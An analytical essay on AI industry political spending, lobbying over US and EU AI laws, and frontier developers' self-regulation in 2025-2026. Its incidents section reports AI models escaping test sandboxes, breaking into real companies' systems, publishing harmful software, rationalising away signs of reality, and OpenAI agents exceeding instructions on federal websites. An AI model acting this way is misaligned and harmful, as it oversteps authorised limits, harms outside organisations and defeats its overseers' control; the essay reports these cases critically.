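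| Sledge, in The Intercept | The two main networks | About $13.1 million (by subtraction) | About $8.2 million | $21.3 million |
| Stan, in The Next Web | The two main networks | About $15 million | More than $8.1 million | About $23 million |
| Rogelberg, in Fortune | All AI super PACs | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million |

The Intercept's $21.3 million combines spending for and against Bores. Subtracting the roughly $8.2 million that Leading the Future spent leaves about $13.1 million from Public First, or $1.9 million less than The Next Web reports. The two outlets probably counted different groups as part of the Public First network, since several allied groups supported Bores and passed money between them. Fortune's $19 million includes groups outside the network. On every count, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future, and the final ratio was at least three to two.

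Even if Leading the Future's money defeated Bores, one of the RAISE Act's authors, the network gained little. Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the act and supports a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech he told the AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

Leading the Future's spending may not have caused Bores's defeat. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single figures until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. That explanation suits Calvin's cause and leaves out the millions of dollars that Bores's supporters spent. Their support could also have lost Bores votes, because Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher suggested in a debate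 that Bores would be beholden to the technology companies backing him. Lasher was also the favourite, and he had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. With so much money on every side, we cannot tell from one race what another million dollars would have achieved.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks both networks were partly sending a message to other politicians. A legislator who writes an AI law without consulting the industry now knows that it may spend $8 million against her, and that Public First may defend her. The threat hasn't deterred everyone. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate, and won. But cases like his don't show how many legislators the threat has deterred, because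 nobody can count the bills they decided not to write.

### The general election

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, about two-fifths of it on Bores, and then became much more cautious. Sledge calculated from official filings and independent ratings that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

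The network's candidate lost the competitive race on which it spent the most. Super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, according to Stan. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (Molly White, 2026) puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and just over $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, and both candidates lost.

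Public First did somewhat better, though its record was also mixed. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat. In Alabama it spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary, but he then lost the general election in a district the state had redrawn to favour his party. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", yet most of the Republicans either network supported lost.

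These losses are weak evidence that AI money repelled voters. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and many Republicans in close races would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. White's figures also need care because they combine crypto and AI spending. The two industries spent $74.7 million backing the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to produce a result, but $64 million of that came from crypto groups and went to a single Senate race in Ohio.

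Victories are no better as evidence, because a group can win often by backing candidates who were likely to win anyway. By July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 chosen candidates had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had yet to face the voters, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Someone who spent nothing and picked 26 candidates, each with a 95 percent chance of winning, would expect about 25 of them to win. White shows that Fairshake, which claimed a success rate of about 92 percent, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

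The industry's clearest defeat came on the same day, when voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan reports. Party loyalty explains less here than in candidate elections, because voters were deciding on the projects themselves. Olson's theory helps to explain why the public organised so well. A data centre's neighbours are a small group with a lot at stake, since they expect noise, demand for water and higher electricity bills. A dangerous frontier model could harm everybody, but nobody knows whether it will. Success against data centres therefore doesn't mean that voters will organise as effectively for rules on frontier models.

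### What the money may still have bought

In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. This is a fair judgement on elections. The industry is rich and the president listens to it, but its largest companies funded opposing campaigns, and its money did not reliably elect the candidates it supported or defeat those it opposed. The results do not fit the simplest version of the first claim, that companies buy a friendly legislature.

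Callander's theory fits them better, because he treats money as only one of four sources of power. Between 2025 and 2026 the industry's spending rose sharply, while hostility to data centres made its message a liability. His idea of a race depends on an industry gaining political power as it grows. But a growing AI industry also builds more data centres and makes more workers fear for their jobs, so for a time it may lose more support than its money can replace. The industry has also divided, as he hoped it would, without a regulator causing it. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about state laws and safety rules, but they have reason to lobby together for permission to build data centres, which both need.

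Election results are also a poor measure of what donors gain, because much of the giving is meant to secure access. A donation to a candidate who is certain to win cannot change the outcome, but it may get the donor a meeting afterwards. AI companies and their executives gave $108,887 directly to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, according to Citation Needed's tracker. Both men held seats that analysts rated safe. A donor who gives almost equally to both leaders can expect to know whichever one controls the House.

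The threat of future spending also remains after a bad election. Leading the Future has $20 million left, enough to pay for its campaign against Bores twice over. White argues that crypto's power in Congress depends on legislators' fear, and that its defeats in November gave them much less reason to be afraid. The same is probably true of AI. But a legislator in a close seat still has to consider how much $8 million of hostile advertising might hurt her, and it may not reassure her much that the same spending failed to stop another candidate's ideas in Manhattan.

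## Whether industry pressure has weakened the rules

A legislator who drops a clause after a company complains may have given in to pressure, or she may have learned that the clause was badly written. The final law looks the same either way. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule is not a product of regulatory capture just because it suits one group. Stronger evidence would be a specific request from a company, a matching change, and no equally good alternative explanation. The main AI bills since 2024 meet this test to very different degrees, and several of the industry's biggest requests failed.

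### California's two bills

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The Attorney General could have sued a developer that did not comply.

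Anthropic told Wiener in July 2024 that it would support the bill only if he amended it. The company objected to a proposed new state agency and to lawsuits against developers whose models had not yet hurt anyone. In August legislators removed the proposed agency from the bill, dropped criminal penalties for false statements and restricted lawsuits filed before any harm had occurred. Wiener said that the amendments dealt with Anthropic's main concerns, so the company almost certainly influenced the text. It did so by making its case in an open letter, and the changes may have improved the bill. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks.

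OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 to the end. OpenAI argued that the federal government should deal with the risks of frontier models, and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, supported it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and also puts its heavier duties on the largest companies, so the size threshold probably didn't decide the veto. SB 53 omits SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe and its requirement that developers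 be able to shut their models down. Legislators also removed a clause on independent audits from SB 53 late in the session. These three requirements would have been the most expensive parts of the law for a company. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

Lobbying is one explanation for the lighter law, but there are others. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they stressed published information, protection for whistleblowers and outside assessment. SB 53 follows much of that advice. Newsom also noted in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor may protect an industry that pays a lot of tax even if it never hires a lobbyist, and limits on campaign donations would not reduce that kind of influence.

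### The ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban would have helped the industry far more than a single veto, because Congress offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to keep the ban. OpenAI had already asked the White House for relief from state rules. Amodei, speaking for Anthropic, opposed the ban in The New York Times, calling it too blunt.

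The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Ted Cruz had tried to save it by tying it to broadband grants, and then by negotiating a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect children and her state's musicians. When Blackburn withdrew from the deal, the ban had no chance of a majority. The opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove the ban once he could not save it. But it was broad enough to defeat some of the richest companies in the world. It included Republican governors and attorneys general of both parties, who did not want Washington to annul their states' laws.

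Republicans in Congress tried again that November, this time hoping to attach the ban to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump wanted this too, but Republicans dropped the idea within weeks. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the measure "controversial" and said that both sides were "kind of dug in". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, credited a coalition of state legislators, parents, faith leaders and unions. ARI was part of that coalition and has reason to praise it, but Thune's remark suggests that the resistance also worried Republican leaders.

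The industry lost twice in six months, despite spending more than $100 million on lobbying in 2025 and having a friendly president whose party controlled both chambers. These defeats are evidence against the view that money reliably buys weak AI law.

### New York and the December order

The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers to release a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology trade groups and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after its sponsors agreed to replace most of the text with that of California's law. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, but New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's.

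The rewrite gave the industry smaller fines and nearly identical duties in two large states. Hochul had a legitimate reason to want matching duties, since a company that must follow two different sets of rules spends money on paperwork that makes nobody safer. Copying California also explains the lower fines and the missing ban, because SB 53 has a similar limit on fines and no such ban. The companies therefore didn't need to win these points again in New York, because the copied text already included whatever they had gained in California, by argument or by pressure.

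Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, days after the defence bill went ahead without the ban. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and he threatened to withhold some broadband grants from states with such laws. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, championed the order. He had made his career in venture capital, and investors and companies had asked for relief from state laws, so industry influence is a plausible explanation. But Trump probably needed little persuading, given his campaign promises.

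The order gave the industry a much weaker version of what Congress had refused. A president cannot repeal a state law, so he has to persuade a court to strike it down or Congress to override it. A court will set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal statute, but Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI. The government's lawyers must therefore rely on harder arguments, such as that a state law burdens interstate commerce. California's SB 53, which the order was meant to discourage, took effect three weeks after the order. Illinois then passed a law that goes further by requiring yearly audits.

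### Europe's delay

The EU's postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties began as a European Commission proposal in November 2025, part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus, ASML and the French developer Mistral, had publicly called for a two-year pause that would also have covered the rules for general-purpose models.

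Industry got part of what it wanted. The duties were postponed by 16 months for hiring software and similar uses, and by a year for AI built into products such as machinery. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers, had already started on time.

The Commission had a practical reason to wait. Companies were supposed to demonstrate compliance by following technical standards, which the European standards bodies were late in producing. Without them, a company would have had to guess what "appropriate" human oversight meant and risk a fine if it guessed wrong. Some delay was therefore likely even without the companies' letter. Lobbying may have made it longer, or made it easier for the Commission to postpone the duties than to issue temporary guidance. Most of the firms that signed the letter were European industrial companies that use AI, so the episode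 provides little evidence about the political power of OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Congress in 2026

After the ban failed, its supporters needed to offer something in exchange for overriding state laws. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have applied something close to California's law nationwide, with the same revenue threshold and a similar definition of catastrophic risk.

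The fines were much larger than California's, at up to $1 million a day rather than $1 million per violation. At the maximum, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay about 0.7 percent of its revenue for as long as the violation lasted.

In return, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use AI. Trahan's office said California would lose a law requiring developers to summarise their training data and part of another law on marking AI-generated content. It said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the national standards. Roll Call points out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

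Whether this would have weakened the rules depends on what the states would have done in those three years. Most of the duties in force in June would have continued, with higher fines. But Brad Carson, who runs ARI and co-founded Public First, objected that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum, because no state could have added to developers' duties. Illinois's audits are an example of what a state can add within a year. ARI bought advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose any ban on state AI laws.

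Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, even though much of the industry favours preemption. The draft would have replaced state rules with federal ones that carried larger fines, and some companies evidently thought the trade wasn't worth it.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) records that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in the same week, on 2 June, and that Sam Altman met congressional leaders within days. The 269 pages of draft legislation would have taken more than two days to write, so if OpenAI influenced them, it did so earlier and in private. Alternatively, the company and the two representatives may both have started from existing state laws.

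### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the developer's size. Its preemption is narrower than the draft's. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes a single national standard for transparency, auditing and catastrophic risk reporting that would leave states free to regulate other aspects of AI development. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the text. In this case, critics of preemption seem to have had more influence than its supporters.

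Events helped the bill's supporters. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment the week the bill was introduced. Her colleague Suhas Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire".

The FRONTIER Act also drops the June draft's protection for employees who report dangers. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the omission, and the essay *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the missing passage the best-designed part of the draft. The essay notes that the new bill still creates a confidential channel through which any member of the public can report an incident. An employee could therefore report a danger to the government, but the bill would not stop the company from firing her for it. The bill would also override the frontier laws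 of three states, so she might lose her current protection under SB 53.

Without a record of a company asking for the change, the omission of the whistleblower passage is weak evidence of lobbying. Developers have an interest in weaker protection for whistleblowers, but the sponsors had cut a very long draft down to nine sections and may have dropped the passage just to get a bill that could pass.

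The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending there in September. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and said the full text would follow.

### The Senate talks

The bill that Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating with Thune would have gone further than either House proposal by combining a duty of care for developers with the power to block unsafe models. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the bill would override state laws only on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) added that companies would have to show they were taking reasonable precautions.

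This resembles the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed two years earlier. The power to block a release goes beyond anything in the final version of that bill. A Republican majority leader was discussing this stronger proposal in September 2026, which suggests that industry pressure does not always weaken proposals.

By 29 September, the bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had run into several obstacles and stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

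- The negotiators disagreed about testing. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, had already predicted trouble when Cantwell made her concerns public.
- Trump still opposed regulation, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported, and a president can veto a bill.
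- Time was short. The House planned to meet for only one week before the election and the Senate for three.
- Cruz had other priorities. He cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess because he wanted to work on child safety, according to Stan.

One of Rozen's sources was a lobbyist taking part in the negotiations, but the other obstacles are enough to explain the delay. A voluntary accord can make a bill seem less urgent, but the heads of the AI companies signed theirs with Trump on the day that news of the stalemate appeared, too late to have caused it.

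In October, Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The table compares the three bipartisan efforts.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Main duties on developers | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
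| Great American AI Act, June draft | Laws on the development of models, for three years | Safety frameworks; fines of up to $1 million a day | The sponsors turned its frontier rules into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Laws on transparency, audits and reporting of catastrophic risk | Risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports | In a House committee; revised summary published 19 November |
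| Senate talks, September | Laws on certain severe risks | Duty of care; government may block unsafe models | Stalled by 29 September |

### What researchers have found about influence

Few individual bills show clearly whether industry pressure weakened them, so researchers have also studied how companies try to influence officials. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the funding and steering of academic research, and nine the control of information.

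These counts record what knowledgeable people found plausible in 2024, not how often each method succeeded. Experts who study capture may also be quicker than others to see it.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses, overwhelmingly from the technology industry, gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach argues that the witnesses presented AI in ways that favoured some forms of regulation and made others seem unworkable or even anti-American.

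The choice of witnesses matters, because senators are unlikely to consider a remedy that nobody at the hearing has described. Still, the industry's own proposals had little success. At the first of these hearings, Altman recommended a federal agency that would license powerful models, and Congress has not created one. One could answer that the request carried no risk for OpenAI if nobody expected Congress to grant it.

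Federal agencies offer better data than hearings because they must consider written public comments before making a rule, and they usually publish those comments. One theory, called information capture, holds that companies use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested part of this theory in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. After removing duplicates and attachments shorter than two pages, among other exclusions, they had 2,664 comments, 709 of them from businesses. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

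Companies' comments cited fewer sources than those of every other group except private individuals, which suggests that companies were not overwhelming officials with evidence. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Companies were also not unusually likely to cite their own work. Slightly more than half of all commenters did so at least once, and 38 commenters, spread across several types of organisation, accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations.

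The study is therefore evidence against one route to capture. But it measures citations, and a frontier developer's most valuable information for an official may be an unpublished test result, which has no citation. Trade associations also cited government documents and laws more than twice as often as individual businesses did, so companies may leave the formal argument to the associations that represent them. Tran and colleagues themselves say that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

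They also suggest that companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a delaying tactic, since the companies supply so little evidence. That claim goes beyond their data, because a company that cites four sources may have written a short practical letter about how a rule would affect its product.

Even a well-argued comment may not change a rule. Love, cited by Tran and colleagues, studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention the comments of well-resourced groups in order to reject them, which helps agencies defend their rules in court. Other studies have found that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do, so the general evidence is mixed.

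### Public opinion

In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough and 21 percent said too far. Pew also asked about a thousand AI experts, and 56 percent of them said not far enough. The experts were much more optimistic than the public about AI itself, so people can want more regulation without disliking the technology.

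Gallup asked about the trade-off more directly in the spring of 2025, and 80 percent of American adults preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Neither pollster named a particular rule or specified its downsides. Someone who wants safety rules in general might still oppose a law that delayed a medical tool she needed. The polls are good evidence of whether people fear too little regulation or too much, but much weaker evidence of which bill they would support.

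The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually win when few voters are paying attention, and lose much of their advantage once an issue becomes prominent. The disputes over AI rules mostly fit this pattern. The ten-year ban was easy to explain to voters, and it failed. SB 53's audit clause, the size of New York's fines and the FRONTIER Act's whistleblower protections received far less attention, and all three changed in the industry's favour.

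The pattern suggests looking for industry influence in a law's definitions, deadlines and penalties. A company that cannot stop a popular law may still be able to shape these details, which largely determine what the law costs it. The pattern doesn't prove that companies caused those quieter changes, since legislators had other reasons for at least some of them.

More voters are now paying attention. McDaniel (2026) reports in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were showing a broader willingness to regulate AI by mid-September 2026, although the process might be slow. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democratic victories in November could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes.

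## What happens when developers set their own limits

While Congress negotiates, frontier developers still make most decisions about how carefully to train and test their models. Even a company run by conscientious people may take more risk than the public would accept. Its owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so other people would bear most of the harm from a very large disaster, as in Ball's example of a $5 trillion cyberattack. The company also falls behind its rivals if it slows down alone.

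### Why two companies might both rush

Suppose two companies are about to release competing models that will earn a combined $10 billion in profit. If they move at the same speed, each earns $5 billion. If only one skips three months of safety work, it reaches customers first and earns $8 billion, leaving $2 billion for the other. A rushed release has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage, while a careful release is safe. Each company is worth $100 billion, which is the most its owners can lose, so their expected loss from rushing is $1 billion. The table shows one company's expected profit after subtracting that loss.

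| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Company rushes | $7 billion | $4 billion |

Each company earns $2 billion more by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and expect $4 billion each, although they would have made $5 billion each if both had been careful. Each rushed release also leaves other people with an expected loss of $4 billion, because it carries a 1 percent chance of $400 billion in damages that the company could not pay.

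In this example, the companies rush only because they have a rival and would bear only part of the damage they cause. A company without a rival would do the safety work, because that would avoid an expected loss of $1 billion without giving anything up. A company that had to pay for all the damage would also be careful, because rushing would bring $3 billion of extra profit but $5 billion of expected damages. Managers would also choose caution if they cared more than half as much about a dollar lost by a stranger as about a dollar lost by a shareholder.

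An executive might therefore sincerely ask for a rule that the company would not follow alone. A law that made both companies do the safety work would raise each one's expected profit from $4 billion to $5 billion. A private agreement could do the same, but either company would gain $2 billion by secretly breaking it, so someone would have to check that both were complying.

Real companies have reasons for restraint that the example leaves out. They release new models every few months, so a company that breaks an agreement may lose its rivals' cooperation next time. Some customers will pay more for a reliable model. The companies' past behavior is evidence of how much these reasons matter.

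### Promises and grades

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to make voluntary commitments on testing, security and research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company earned a point if public documents showed that it had done what it promised. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, but the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Some may guard their weights well without publishing how, so the low score is stronger evidence that companies disclose little than that their security is poor.

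*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. They were low partly because nobody can yet calculate the chance of an AI disaster as engineers do for a reactor. But a company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52 percent, so every developer could have done much better with methods already in use.

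The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. In the table, "existential safety" means preparing for AI that could escape human control.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
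|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Small changes in these letter grades mean little. OpenAI fell to a C with a score of 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and several of its reviewers had publicly warned of them, so a different panel might have been more generous. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades also do not certify how safely a model performs in use. For example, OpenAI came first for risk assessment, but in July its models attacked another company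 during a test.

The index's most useful finding is that by June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had listed conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies shared. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the retreat happened before governments had a durable alternative in place. The two-company example predicts this retreat, since slowing down alone puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when a rival is close behind.

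### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity tests and, on 30 July, reported three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

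In all three cases, the instructions told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. One model reached a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

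Anthropic at first called these cases closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, but it changed its mind in September after replaying parts of the incidents with altered evidence. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that their surroundings were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. It found no sign that the models had goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done.

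Meta and Google also confirmed intrusions by their models. CNN reported Meta's in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. It has since added monitoring, isolated its test environments more thoroughly, set requirements for the outside firms that run tests, and given METR wide access for an independent investigation. Its newer models behave better, though not well. When Anthropic recreated one of the scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two later models did so about 30 percent of the time. The later models did so only after correctly stating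 that the scenario was simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

Anthropic and OpenAI deserve some credit for publishing these accounts, and one disclosure prompted another. But the process was slow and depended on the companies' willingness to look. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face days later, from Hugging Face. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reported the state's allegation that the company had disclosed only 28 of these incidents. California law requires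 developers to report some incidents, but a company cannot report one it has not noticed. A developer that has disclosed nothing may be more careful than OpenAI, or it may not have searched its records.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's response to the attack is the best evidence that a developer will slow down without a law. In August it delayed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

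OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to the company's research from these precautions. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20 units of computing for every 100 units monitored. This expense suggests that the precautions were not only for show.

OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that the company's monitors had detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the company caught the problem itself, which suggests that the work done in August had helped. The public heard of the pause only after several days. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*,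 linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure on 25 September that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer.

No federal order forced either pause. Condon reported that Trump told reporters in September the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But OpenAI was under pressure from legislators calling for a slowdown and from employee resignations, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The head of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

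The pauses count against a strict reading of the two-company example, in which nobody slows down alone. But each lasted less than three weeks and followed an incident. A company may accept a two-week delay to repair a fault it has just discovered and still refuse a six-month one to guard against a fault that nobody has seen. OpenAI has not treated its own restraint as sufficient. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to enact safety and security requirements and to change the incentives that companies face.

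### A shared limit on capability

In September, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company might coordinate a pause with its rivals. The company made a more specific proposal in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on 22 November that suggested a ceiling on capability. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI developers to agree on such limits and to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

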